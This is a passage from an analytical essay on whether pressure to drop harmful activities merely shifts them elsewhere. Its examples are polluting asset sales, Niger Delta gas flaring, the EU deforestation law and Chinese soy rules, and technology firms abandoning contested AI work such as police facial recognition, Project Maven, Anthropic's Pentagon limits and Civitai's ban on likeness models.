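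The sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160 percent on average, a large percentage partly because the average rating was close to zero. The main rating in the working paper is a company's environmental strengths minus its weaknesses, and it averages 0.15. In that version, the score rose by about 0.22 points after a sale, as if roughly one seller in five had gained a strength or lost a weakness. Sellers also became about 5 percentage points less likely to face EPA enforcement, against an average of 7 percent. Part of this drop must be mechanical, since inspectors have fewer polluting plants to act against after a company sells some.

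Many sellers stayed connected to their plants through business ties with the buyers. Duchin and colleagues compared each actual buyer with five other companies in the same industry that had made acquisitions. Companies that already supplied the seller, bought from it or shared a joint venture with it were much more likely to be the buyer. In 2015, for example, Sumitomo Rubber bought Goodyear's share of their North American tyre joint venture. Sellers were also more likely to start doing business with the buyer after the deal.

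Polluting plants tended to be sold to business partners, and the sellers' ratings improved afterward, but sales of non-polluting assets showed neither pattern. This contrast is the best evidence that pollution affected the choice of buyer, because the ordinary commercial reasons for selling to a partner, such as the partner's knowledge of the plant, would apply to non-polluting assets too.

### Emissions that left Europe's accounts

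*Out of sight, out of mind* (Berg, Ma and Streitz, 2024) found a similar pattern in carbon emissions worldwide. After the 2015 Paris climate agreement, large companies under growing investor pressure, most of them European, sold polluting assets to less prominent companies. Berg and colleagues estimate that these companies sold assets responsible for 369 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, mostly from Europe to the rest of the world.

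In an earlier version, from 2023, Berg and colleagues found that large emitters had cut their emissions by 11 to 15 percent after the agreement, relative to listed companies that attract less attention. Most of that cut came from selling assets rather than closing them, and there was no sign of greater effort to reduce emissions in other ways. An investor who took this cut as proof that pressure works would mostly be counting emissions that had moved off these companies' records and were now reported by someone else or not reported at all.

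The 369 million tonnes are emissions that moved from one company's accounts to another's, not additional emissions. The sales increase total emissions only if the new owners emit more than the old ones would have. Checking this requires emissions data for the assets themselves, which satellites can provide for oil fields.

### The Umuechem oil field

Oil wells usually also bring up gas. If the operator has no pipeline or customer for it, the cheapest option is often to burn it at the site, which is called flaring. Flares give off carbon dioxide and some unburned methane. Because flares are hot, satellites can measure them at night whether or not the owner publishes anything.

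Malek, Baxter and colleagues used such data in *Transferred Emissions*, a 2022 report by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group. They examined the Umuechem field in the Niger Delta, which lies in a licence block called OML 17. In January 2021, Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold their stake in the block to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, part of the Nigerian group Heirs Holdings. Shell's local unit said it received $533 million, according to Energy Voice. The table combines EDF's figures with the weekly peaks reported by Nexus Media News.

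| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Shell, TotalEnergies, Eni | Trans-Niger Oil & Gas |
| Pledge to end routine flaring | Yes, by 2025 or 2030 | None |
| Usual flaring (cubic feet a week) | Almost none since 2013 | About 4.1 million |
| Peak flaring (cubic feet a week) | About 2 million | About 10 million |

The timing is strong evidence that the change of owner mattered. The field had gone more than seven years with almost no routine flaring, and the increase came right after the sale. But Trans-Niger also planned to triple oil production from the block, and more oil usually means more gas. Malek and colleagues report the volume of gas flared but not the field's oil output, so their data can't show whether the new owner flared more gas per barrel or produced more barrels. At 4.1 million cubic feet a week, Umuechem would also account for only about a thousandth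 of Nigeria's flaring in 2025.

Malek and colleagues chose the field from deals they already considered risky, and they warn that their cases are not representative. Their two Texan examples are less persuasive. In one, Oasis Petroleum, a listed company, sold its wells in the Delaware Basin to a company backed by private equity. The report's heading for this case is "significantly higher flaring", but flaring at these wells stayed the same while flaring across the basin fell by 38 percent. Before the sale, Oasis was flaring 11.7 percent of its gas there, compared with 4 percent at similar producers.

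Apache sold 859 old, unplugged wells to a small company, Slant Operating. At its past rate, Slant would need more than 120 years to plug them all. That rate dates from before Slant owned most of these wells, so it may not be much of a guide to what the company will do now.

EDF found that 155 of 2,995 oil and gas deals between 2017 and 2021 moved assets from companies with a net-zero target to companies without one, about twice as many as went the other way. In another count, 298 deals had a seller that had promised to end routine flaring and a buyer that had not. In most deals, neither side had made any such commitment. EDF applied companies' early 2022 commitments to every deal, so some sellers counted as having a pledge had none when they sold.

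### Newer figures from the Niger Delta

Flaring has increased elsewhere in the same block. According to satellite data that the monitoring group SkyTruth analysed for Climate Home News (2026), flaring at the Agbada field doubled immediately after the 2021 sale, almost doubled again the next year and stayed near that level. At Nkali it was nearly four times higher in the year after the sale. A farmer at Umuechem told Premium Times that heat from the flare was still withering her vegetables (*Oil Companies Violate Nigerian Laws, Flare Gas, Face No Sanctions*, 2026).

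The new owner now says it wants to end routine flaring. In December 2025 the group's operating company held a ceremony for agreements to capture the gas (Heirs Energies, 2025). Majorwaves Energy Report's *Heirs Energies*, a favorable trade profile, reports that since the takeover the block's gas production has risen from 50 million to over 120 million cubic feet a day, and sales from 30 million to 100 million. Unsold gas therefore stayed at around 20 million cubic feet a day but fell from 40 percent of production to about 17 percent. These figures don't measure flaring, because operators also use unsold gas as fuel or pump it back underground. They do suggest that by 2025 the block was wasting a smaller share of its gas, though the amount flared may not have fallen.

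A much larger transfer followed in 2025, when Shell sold its remaining onshore business in Nigeria to Renaissance, a group of mostly local companies, for $2.4 billion. The research group Data Desk found that average daily flaring in the year to March 2026 was 93 percent higher than the year before in OML 28, 390 percent higher in OML 21, and more than 20 times higher at one location (Little Bunker, 2026). Renaissance replied that it has a multi-year plan to reduce flaring. Shell said it could not comment on assets under new owners.

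Hallmark News reports that the sale helped Shell claim zero routine flaring across its operations, and that Shell has since traded about 11 million barrels of oil from facilities it used to own. The Dutch research group SOMO found that Shell had also lent money to, or agreed to buy oil from, several companies that bought its Nigerian assets. Duchin and colleagues found the same kinds of ties among American manufacturers.

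The national figures are more mixed. The World Bank partly blamed an earlier 12 percent rise in Nigerian flaring on international companies selling fields to operators without the money or skill to capture gas, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria's gas flaring surges 12% despite oil growth*. The state oil company and smaller, mostly Nigerian companies accounted for 75 percent of that increase. But Nairametrics reports that flaring and oil production both rose by 8 percent in 2025, so flaring per barrel stayed about the same. Nigeria's regulator told Al-Monitor (2026) that higher gas output explained the increase. Many fields had just changed hands, so flaring per barrel should have risen if the new owners were generally much more wasteful, though improvements elsewhere could have hidden this effect.

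A seller's pledge is also a poor guide to what it would have done if it had kept the asset, so comparing the buyer's actual flaring with that pledge makes the sale look worse than it was. TotalEnergies says it has ended routine flaring in Nigeria, but Simon (2026), in *PREMIUM TIMES investigates TotalEnergies' 'zero routine flaring' claim*, found persistent flares at two of its assets there. The Examination's *Oil companies say they're ending routine gas flaring* (2026) reports the same of Exxon, Occidental and Diamondback, three listed American companies.

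### Could lower prices for dirty assets help?

Even if a sold plant pollutes as much as before, widespread pressure to sell might reduce pollution in the long run by making such plants worth less. Suppose a plant earns $10 million a year indefinitely. A buyer who can raise money at 8 percent would pay up to $125 million for it. If lenders and shareholders are wary of polluters and want 10 percent, the plant is worth only $100 million. The buyer still runs it because it still earns $10 million a year, but nobody would any longer spend $110 million to build another like it.

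There is some evidence of such a discount. In the working paper, Duchin and colleagues compared the stock market gains of buyers and sellers when a deal was announced. Buyers gained about $400 million more than sellers in deals for the dirtiest quarter of plants, but nearly $800 million less in deals for the cleanest quarter. This suggests that owners had to accept low prices to get rid of the dirtiest plants. The comparison covers only 110 deals, because both companies had to be listed, so it excludes private buyers, who matter most here.

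Pressure from investors may also reach companies that nobody has targeted. In *Voice Through Divestment*, Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo found that widely shared pledges to sell fossil fuel shares lowered the share prices of all high-carbon companies, including those whose shares the pledging investors had not sold. That would be a boosting effect, at least among listed companies. A private buyer has no share price, so it would feel the effect only through its lenders or when it tries to resell the asset.

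It is doubtful that the effect is big enough to matter. *To Starve or to Stoke* (Pless 2023) concludes that divestment could raise polluters' cost of capital, but that nobody knows whether the increase would be large enough to cut their investment much. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) cites recent work in which Berk and van Binsbergen question how far investors can help cleaner companies grow by lowering their cost of capital. Duchin and colleagues found no sign that dirty plants closed sooner after a sale or that sellers replaced them with new ones, though they note that these effects may take longer to appear than the period their data cover.

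### Telling leakage from ordinary trade

Companies have always sold plants and oil fields, usually for reasons unrelated to the environment. Malek and colleagues list several, such as paying off debt, which was why Occidental sold $9.2 billion of assets in 2021. In the Niger Delta, the large oil companies left after years of sabotage, oil theft and spills, according to S&P Global (2024). Eni told Midstream Business that it does not regard asset sales as a way to cut emissions, and that it had not been the operator at Umuechem. Shell, however, has publicly called asset sales "a key part" of its effort to reach net zero.

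A sale helps the seller meet its climate targets whatever its motive for selling, as Oxford Law Blogs points out. If theft and sabotage would have driven Shell out of the delta anyway, the extra flaring under Renaissance is still a real harm, but it isn't leakage from environmental campaigns because they didn't cause it. Shell's claim to have ended routine flaring would be just as misleading as if campaigns had prompted the sale.

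To show leakage, researchers would need evidence that pressure caused the sale and that the asset then polluted more than it would have under its old owner. Duchin and colleagues have reasonable evidence for the first part, since pressure led companies to sell polluting plants but not other assets, but they found no evidence for the second. At Umuechem, flaring increased greatly, but there is no proof that climate pressure led to the sale. None of these studies establishes both parts for the same assets.

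Better evidence should be possible in Nigeria, where satellites already record the flares and the government delayed some of the sales. Researchers could compare flaring per barrel in blocks that had changed hands with flaring in blocks whose sale was still awaiting approval. The original owners in both groups wanted to sell, so the comparison would remove much of the difference between companies that sell and companies that stay. However, an owner about to leave may stop maintaining its equipment, which would make the buyer look better than it is.

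Campaigners can also use the continuing ties between sellers and buyers. A company that still buys oil from its old fields can set conditions for its supplier, just as a food company can for a palm oil mill. Holland (2023) reports that EDF and the investor group Ceres want sellers to go further and write their emissions plans into the contract of sale, so that the buyer has to continue them. Such a clause might lower the price a buyer will pay, and it works only if the seller, or a bank that financed the deal, is prepared to enforce it years after the sale.

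## The European Union's deforestation law

A law can bind every company that sells in a market, including importers unknown to campaigners, whereas a clause in a contract of sale binds only the companies that sign it. The European Union's deforestation law, adopted in 2023, turns a promise much like those of the soy traders and palm oil refiners into a condition of sale. Companies don't have to comply until 30 December 2026, so the evidence on leakage comes from projections, older private rules, and how exporters have acted as the date approaches.

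### Whom the law binds

The law covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and products made from them, such as leather and chocolate. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains, companies may sell these goods in the EU only if the goods are deforestation-free, legally produced and covered by a due diligence statement, in which a company declares that it has checked the first two conditions. Goods don't count as deforestation-free if they come from land where anyone cleared forest after 31 December 2020, even if national law allowed the clearing.

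According to the European Commission, the rule applies to any company that places the goods on the EU market or exports them from it. A soy meal importer that shoppers have never heard of therefore faces the same rule as a famous food brand. The compliance consultancy Freyr Solutions says companies must collect the coordinates of the plot where the goods were produced, along with the country, supplier and quantity. National authorities can compare the coordinates with satellite maps of forest loss.

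Under an amendment from December 2025, only the company that first places the goods on the EU market has to file a statement, so a chocolate maker that buys its cocoa from a European importer no longer files one. The law now puts most of the work on the importer, whereas a market campaign would target the chocolate maker first and rely on it to press its suppliers.

Each member state sets its own penalties, which may include confiscation and, for serious or repeated offences, a temporary ban on trading. The maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of a company's yearly turnover in the EU. Under the 2023 text, authorities must each year check at least 3 percent of the companies that import from countries with a standard risk rating, such as Brazil and Indonesia.

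An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of whom to check. An importer with an EU turnover of €100 million could face a fine of €4 million. If authorities picked 3 percent of importers at random and fined every offender that amount, the expected fine would be

0.03 × €4 million = €120,000 a year

An importer that spends €80 million on soy saves €800,000 if it gets a 1 percent discount for buying from newly cleared land. Fines alone would be a weak deterrent in this case. But authorities are supposed to focus on risky importers, and losing a shipload of soy or access to the market could cost far more than the fine.

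The law was originally due to apply on 30 December 2024. The EU postponed it by a year, and then by another year through Regulation 2025/2650, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) a week before the new deadline. Large and medium companies now have to comply from 30 December 2026, and most micro and small ones from 30 June 2027, though small timber companies have the earlier date. A third delay looks unlikely. Condon's *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) reported that a September webinar for Australian exporters seemed to remove any doubt about the start date. A month later, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) warned that palm oil giants risked breaking the rules.

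### Clean lots for Europe

An exporter can comply by making everything it buys meet the rule, or by setting aside compliant lots for Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Villoria and colleagues simulated a European rule for soy and found it almost as effective as a Chinese one, because their model assumed that exporters would make all their purchases comply. Lyons-White, Cammelli and colleagues, in *Supply chain structures shape governance options and outcomes for deforestation-risk commodities*, cite less optimistic projections from 2024, in which the law has a modest effect that leakage undermines.

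Markets outside the EU are large enough to take the goods it does not buy. Brazil exported 69.57 million tonnes of soybeans in the first half of 2026, and 48.32 million tonnes (69 percent) were bound for China, according to Global Times' *Brazilian soybean industry expects historically high export volumes to China* (2026). Europe shared the remaining 31 percent with every other foreign buyer. Indonesia, itself a producer, is the largest market for palm oil.

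Sorting soy by origin also looks feasible. More than 1,500 Brazilian municipalities supply soy to China, but Global Canopy's *The 'Beijing-Brasília effect'* attributes 75 percent of the deforestation risk in this trade to 73 of them. A trader could send soy from those 73 to China and fill European orders from the other municipalities, without any farmer having to change anything. The main obstacle is the cost of separate silos and ships.

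Recent deals suggest that exporters will take on that cost if someone pays them for it. In June 2026, a meat importers' association in Tianjin agreed to buy 50,000 tonnes of certified deforestation-free beef from Brazil before 2028, at an estimated premium of 5 to 10 percent. The association expects to sell the beef in premium supermarkets and expensive restaurants, which makes it a separate product. The big packers could probably fill the order by sorting the cattle they already buy, in which case the premium would pay for tracing without changing ranching. Xinhua's *China's growing appetite for climate-conscious food helps protect Brazil's rainforest* (2026) instead presents the deal as a shift that is reshaping production in Brazil.

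The soy deals are also for separate lots. The Chinese state trader COFCO needed time to find and certify suitable beans for the first Chinese order with a deforestation-free clause, according to Dialogue Earth's *China imports first 'zero-deforestation' soybeans from Brazil*. That order was for 50,000 tonnes. In 2025 COFCO's international arm agreed with two dairy companies to supply 1.5 million tonnes of audited soybeans to China by 2030, or about 300,000 tonnes a year. This is well under 1 percent of what Brazil ships to China.

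COFCO also agreed in June 2026 to move most of its soybean trade with a Thai oil producer to certified beans. Its standard prohibits any land-use change from 2020 onwards (eFeedLink, 2026). The cutoff is close to Europe's, so this might be an early boosting effect, in which a trader that has built a clean supply for one market starts offering it in another. But the published volumes are far too small to use up the existing clean supply and force growers to change.

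Meanwhile, COFCO buys other soy under looser conditions. Ojeda (2026), in *Bunge, Cofco, ADM and CHS traded soybeans with farmer cited for deforestation*, reports that it was one of four traders that dealt with a farmer in the state of Piauí after Brazil's environmental agency had found 1,800 hectares of unauthorised clearing on one of his farms. The EU law would not necessarily prevent such a purchase, because it applies to individual plots. A farmer can sell soy from his old fields to Europe and soy from newly cleared fields to buyers elsewhere.

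The law also leaves out land that doesn't meet its definition of forest, which requires trees taller than five metres and a canopy covering more than a tenth of the ground. Much of the Cerrado is more open than that or has shorter trees. A farmer could legally clear such land in 2027 and still sell soy grown there in the EU.

### What China asks of Brazilian soy

China could have closed much of this gap. In 2025 it was in early talks with Brazil about an exclusive soybean supply chain called "Soja China", with full traceability and limits on deforestation. 3tres3's *Brazil and China negotiate exclusive sustainable soybean chain* (2025) described the chain's requirements as similar to the EU's but less strict. Chinese buyers were also drafting their own sustainability rules, and an early version included a zero-deforestation requirement modeled on the Amazon Soy Moratorium.

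The growers' association in Mato Grosso lobbied against the draft, and the buyers dropped it. On 1 July 2026 the chamber of commerce that represents China's food importers published a protocol that requires Brazilian suppliers to obey only Brazil's environmental law, as Biofuels Digest's *China accepts Brazil's environmental law for soybean imports* (2026) reports. The growers had also objected to a plan to block some farmers by taxpayer number, which would have covered everything a farmer sells, including soy from farms with a clean record.

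The table compares how three rules treat soy from Amazon forest that a farmer cleared legally.

| Rule | Cleared in 2015 | Cleared in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Soy Moratorium | Refused | Refused |
| EU law | Accepted | Refused |
| Chinese industry protocol | Accepted | Accepted |

The protocol could still help if Chinese buyers check for illegal clearing more carefully than Brazil does. But a farmer who clears forest legally after 2026 loses only European customers and can still sell to China, the biggest buyer.

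Lyons-White and colleagues argue that the EU law weakened the soy moratorium because its later cutoff let growers who opposed the pact say that even Europe accepted land the traders refused. This is plausible, but Mato Grosso's threat to the traders' tax incentives better explains when the traders left.

### What a buyer can enforce

How the trade in soy, beef and cocoa works partly determines whether traders can keep products from cleared land out of their supply. Lyons-White and colleagues studied this through 242 interviews and 26 focus groups between 2019 and 2022 with farmers, traders, manufacturers and officials. They asked how much information a buyer needs from its suppliers, whether a common standard can express it, and whether the suppliers can provide it.

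Buyers and suppliers can deal at arm's length when a common standard exists and suppliers can meet it, as they did under the soy moratorium. If suppliers can't meet the standard, the buyer has to train them, make them dependent on the buyer, or take over part of the chain. In Ghana, for example, Barry Callebaut, Cargill and two other cocoa traders bought or set up the licensed companies that buy beans from farmers.

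| Supply chain | Suppliers' ability to comply | Coverage | Separate clean and ordinary streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soy, Brazilian Amazon | High | 95% of exports | Hardly any |
| Cattle, Brazilian Amazon | Mixed | 75% of slaughterhouse purchases in three states | Yes |
| Palm oil, Indonesia | Mixed | 70% of firms, on paper | Yes |
| Cocoa, West Africa | Low | 26% of global trade | Yes |

Soy is the exception because growers had few other buyers. Some traders specialised in soy that the moratorium had blocked, but they paid less for it because they knew the farmer had to sell. Ranchers, by contrast, could easily find another buyer for an animal that one slaughterhouse turned away, because seven of the eight slaughterhouses in the study couldn't get enough cattle to run at full capacity.

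The cocoa figure shows how a commitment can cover less of the supply than its signatories' market share suggests. Companies that use 85 percent of the world's cocoa joined the main forest pact in West Africa, but at first they applied it only to the beans they bought directly. In 2019, 55 percent of cocoa exports from Côte d'Ivoire were untraceable.

Cocoa also exposes a weakness in the plot coordinates the EU requires, which can prove that a legal plot exists but not that the beans in the sack came from it. Many farmers mix beans from several plots, and cooperatives sell to both committed and ordinary buyers. A trader in Côte d'Ivoire told the researchers that anyone who claims to be certain where the beans grew is lying. An inspector can check whether the declared quantity is more than the plot could yield, but this would catch only crude laundering.

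These interviews took place before the EU adopted its law, and a legal penalty may persuade buyers who ignored a voluntary pact. The effect should be greatest in cocoa, because Europe is the main buyer and growers have fewer alternatives, but cocoa farmers are also the least able to comply.

### Certification across whole countries

Certification provides a longer record of what happens when only part of a crop meets a rule. In *Voluntary sustainability standards can mitigate deforestation-export trade-offs*, Maertens, Boonaert and colleagues (2025) studied 12 standards for seven crops in 125 producing countries between 2012 and 2020, when the certified area grew from 10.2 million to 16.8 million hectares. They tested whether deforestation for a crop fell in countries where more of that crop's area became certified. They counted clearing across each country, so their totals include clearing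 that moves from certified farms to nearby uncertified ones, which studies of individual farms miss.

Researchers found no significant overall link between certified area and deforestation. A 1 percent increase in certified oil palm area was associated with 0.05 to 0.10 percent less deforestation for palm oil, but the same increase in certified cocoa area was associated with 0.14 to 0.24 percent more deforestation for cocoa. The palm oil result disappeared when the researchers allowed five years between clearing and planting instead of three, perhaps because the longer period captures more indirect clearing. These are correlations, and the cocoa result might mean that certifiers signed up farmers where cocoa was already spreading into forest.

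Certification was associated with less forest lost per tonne exported and per dollar earned. A country's exports could therefore grow with less damage per unit, though total forest loss did not necessarily fall. Maertens and colleagues also found that standards with stronger enforcement did better, while stricter criteria alone made little difference. That is mildly encouraging for the EU law, provided that national authorities use their legal powers to enforce it.

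### Small farmers and the objections of producer countries

Lyons-White and colleagues note that critics expect the law to favour large companies and shut out small farmers. Private policies have already had this effect in places. Farmers living near a protected forest in Côte d'Ivoire said their cooperative had expelled them because of a company's forest policy: "It hurts, we cried every day." In Indonesia, company pledges covered 89 percent of small palm oil farmers on paper, but only 46 percent of small farmers' plots were within the supply areas of mills that had made a pledge. Many of these farmers knew little about the requirements, and one plantation company described the policies as remote from producers.

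Farmers who could not comply mostly kept an income because buyers who did not require compliance still took their crop. This leakage weakens a forest policy but also protects the poorest producers from it. If China and Indonesia adopted Europe's rule, it would save more forest, but farmers without papers or a map of their land would have nowhere to sell.

Governments have objected mainly to Europe overriding their own laws. In September 2024 Brazil's agriculture and foreign ministers asked the EU to suspend the law, which they called unilateral and punitive. The agriculture ministry took a similar view of the soy moratorium, and its representative told a Senado Federal hearing that the Forest Code should be the standard. Since April 2025 Brazil has also had a law allowing it to suspend trade concessions in response to unilateral measures that hurt its exports. Aprosoja Brasil's *Balanço Anual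 2025* (2025) counts this law as a success for the growers' strategy.

The European Commission answers that Europe is partly responsible for the deforestation because it consumes the goods. It also argues that the law has already made supply chains more transparent and opened new markets for deforestation-free products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*. Its main concessions have been delays and less paperwork. Environment commissioner Jessika Roswall, quoted by CDE Almería, said the latest changes gave partner countries "clarity and predictability". None of this addresses Brazil's objection, because the law still bars crops from land that Brazilian farmers cleared legally.

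Small businesses in low-risk countries can file a single simplified declaration, but this does little for small farmers in the tropics because it helps only those who place goods on the EU market themselves. A cocoa farmer who sells to a village buyer doesn't file a declaration, and the importer still needs her farm's coordinates.

Training would help her more, and the EU funds some of it. Companies have less reason to pay for it, because a farmer who learns to meet the standard can sell to a competitor. One palm oil trader complained that suppliers it had supported "left us behind" when they got better offers. The palm oil company Musim Mas has nonetheless trained more than 10,000 farmers. Lyons-White and colleagues suggest that governments set up shared training funds and reward contributors with tax breaks or lighter due diligence. Tax breaks seem safer, because importers facing fewer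 checks could more easily bring in goods from cleared land.

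## AI work that large technology firms gave up

The European law and most of the campaigns before it target what companies buy. When a technology company gives up a contested use of AI, a seller leaves the market instead, and its customers look for another supplier. A seller is easier to replace in software than in timber, because a software company can serve one more police department at little extra cost, while a forest owner has to cut more trees to replace a neighbour's timber.

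The formula for a forest closed to logging shows roughly how much this matters. In the earlier example, a 1 percent rise in price brought 1 percent more supply, and leakage was about 47 percent. If the same rise brings 10 percent more supply and nothing else changes, leakage is 10 / (10 + 1.1), or about 90 percent. Software is probably closer to the second case, as long as rivals' products are about as good.

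This applies only to sales the company would have made if it had stayed. If it had few customers, the market for the contested use can survive without another firm taking over the company's work.

### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of facial recognition within four days of each other. Privacy campaigners had been raising concerns for several years, according to Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement*. The companies' promises differed, according to EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) and Fortune (2020).

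| Company | What it promised to stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose facial recognition software | No end date |
| Amazon | Police use of its Rekognition software | One year, later extended indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Sales to American police departments | Until a national law regulates police use |

Consumer Reports noted that Amazon's promise did not cover federal agencies, including the FBI and the immigration authorities.

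The specialist vendors Clearview AI, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient told CNN (2020) that they would keep selling facial recognition technology to the police, and several executives at such firms said their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. Clearview already had about 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada. The Japanese company NEC licensed its software to about 20 law enforcement agencies, and the French company Idemia worked with the New York police. Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements* cites a policy associate at Georgetown Law as saying that most police contracts were with companies people have never heard of. When Microsoft's president announced the company's policy, he said Microsoft was not selling the technology to American police departments anyway.

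Police mostly kept using the facial recognition products they already had, and there seems to be no count of departments that switched from Amazon or IBM to another vendor. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive said that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. That total covers several years and comes from an interested party, and it doesn't show whether Clearview grew faster because the big companies had left.

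The companies may have had more influence on the law than on the market, though the evidence is thin. IBM announced its withdrawal in a letter to Congress, and Amazon urged Congress to regulate facial recognition. Democrats introduced a police reform bill on the same day as IBM's letter, so the withdrawals can't have prompted it. The bill would have required a warrant before police could run facial recognition on body-camera footage, but it never became law.

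Maine banned most government use of facial recognition in 2021. Virginia largely barred local police from using it that year, then allowed it again with conditions in 2022. These laws may have been easier to pass once three large technology companies were asking for rules or staying out of the market. But legislators had already begun to restrict the technology before then, as San Francisco did in 2019 when it banned its own agencies from using it.

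### Project Maven after Google

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify objects in drone video, and Google was one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work. In June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The pressure came mainly from staff, who can be as hard for a company like Google to replace as customers.

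Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon kept the project going after Google left. Palantir now runs the project's main product, the Maven Smart System, which combines data for military analysts and commanders. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million a year later.

The evidence of replacement is better here than for facial recognition, because Google left a specific project and other companies did the work. Not all of Palantir's $1.3 billion should count as leakage, since the system now does far more than label drone video and the Pentagon would probably have expanded it even if Google had stayed. Google's exit may have slowed the project while the Pentagon found other engineers, but nobody seems to have measured a delay.

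Google later returned to military work. In February 2025 it removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions. No law enforced Google's pledge, and a pledge that depends on staff pressure can lapse when that pressure weakens or the business becomes more attractive.

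### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic did not give up military work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close ties between the military and all four companies, based on records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. By early 2026 Anthropic was the only company that had supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Its model, Claude, was also built into the Maven Smart System.

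Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in late February that the company permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its limits. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified systems (Kahn, 2026).

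In this case, a customer was punishing a supplier for having too many limits, which is the reverse of the usual market campaign. Mato Grosso did something similar when it threatened the soy traders' tax incentives.

Replacing Anthropic took more than seven months. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). On 31 August it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Two weeks later officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A Korean report that cites the BBC puts the end of Claude's use in early October (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The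 Pentagon had aimed for the end of August but missed the date because Claude was built into so many systems.

The contract therefore moved almost completely, after some delay, but it is much less clear that the two refused uses moved with it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, OpenAI said its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance and has more safeguards than any earlier deal for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. If that is right, the Pentagon changed suppliers without gaining the uses that Anthropic had refused.

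It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had rejected from Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the department already "reflects" these principles "in law and policy", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's limits may therefore mostly restate rules that the Pentagon already accepted, while Anthropic's would have held even if the rules changed. Either way, OpenAI's assurances don't cover the work that went to Google and xAI.

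Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, and she blocked a government-wide ban on its products. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of the company under a different law. The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

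In the week after the designation, however, more than a million consumers a day signed up for Claude, and it became the top AI app in more than 20 countries, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody has shown that this made up for the lost contracts, but the consumer response may explain why OpenAI was so keen to say that its deal had better safeguards. A firm that takes over the work may have to copy some of the limits, at least in its public statements, if it also sells to the public.

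### Why Civitai banned models of real people

The image site Civitai gave up hosting adapters that reproduce real people's likenesses, a field it had dominated. Adapters are small add-on files that teach a general image model to draw a particular person, object or style, and Civitai's users share them along with other AI models for making pictures. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) puts the site's audience at 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them, or 15 percent, were adapters made to reproduce a real person's likeness. Many people used these adapters to make sexual images, though not all of the adapters were meant for that. The people depicted were overwhelmingly women, according to *Deepfakes on Demand*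 (2025).

Civitai also let users pay each other for custom work. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 requests for such work, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and confirmed that 323 asked for images or models of real people. Some of these requests were explicit, which the site's rules already prohibited.

Payment companies forced Civitai to tighten its content rules. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped people from earning money from content that showed real people (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). It still lost its card processor, and card payments stopped on 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The day before, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, even harmless ones, which it said was a condition for continuing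 talks with specialist payment companies (*Policy Update*, 2025).

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, and that 404 Media's own reporting had increased the pressure. Most people had never heard of Civitai, so a boycott would have had little effect on it. But it needed to take card payments, so payment companies could put pressure on it, much as a bank can put pressure on a slaughterhouse that has no brand but needs a loan.

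### Where the models went

Users started saving copies before the ban. They organised the archiving on the chat service Discord and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15 percent of the 33,804 adapters in the earlier survey. The share that survived is probably higher, because people also kept private copies and used other sites. The volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the re-uploaded models would account for more than 15 percent of the use.

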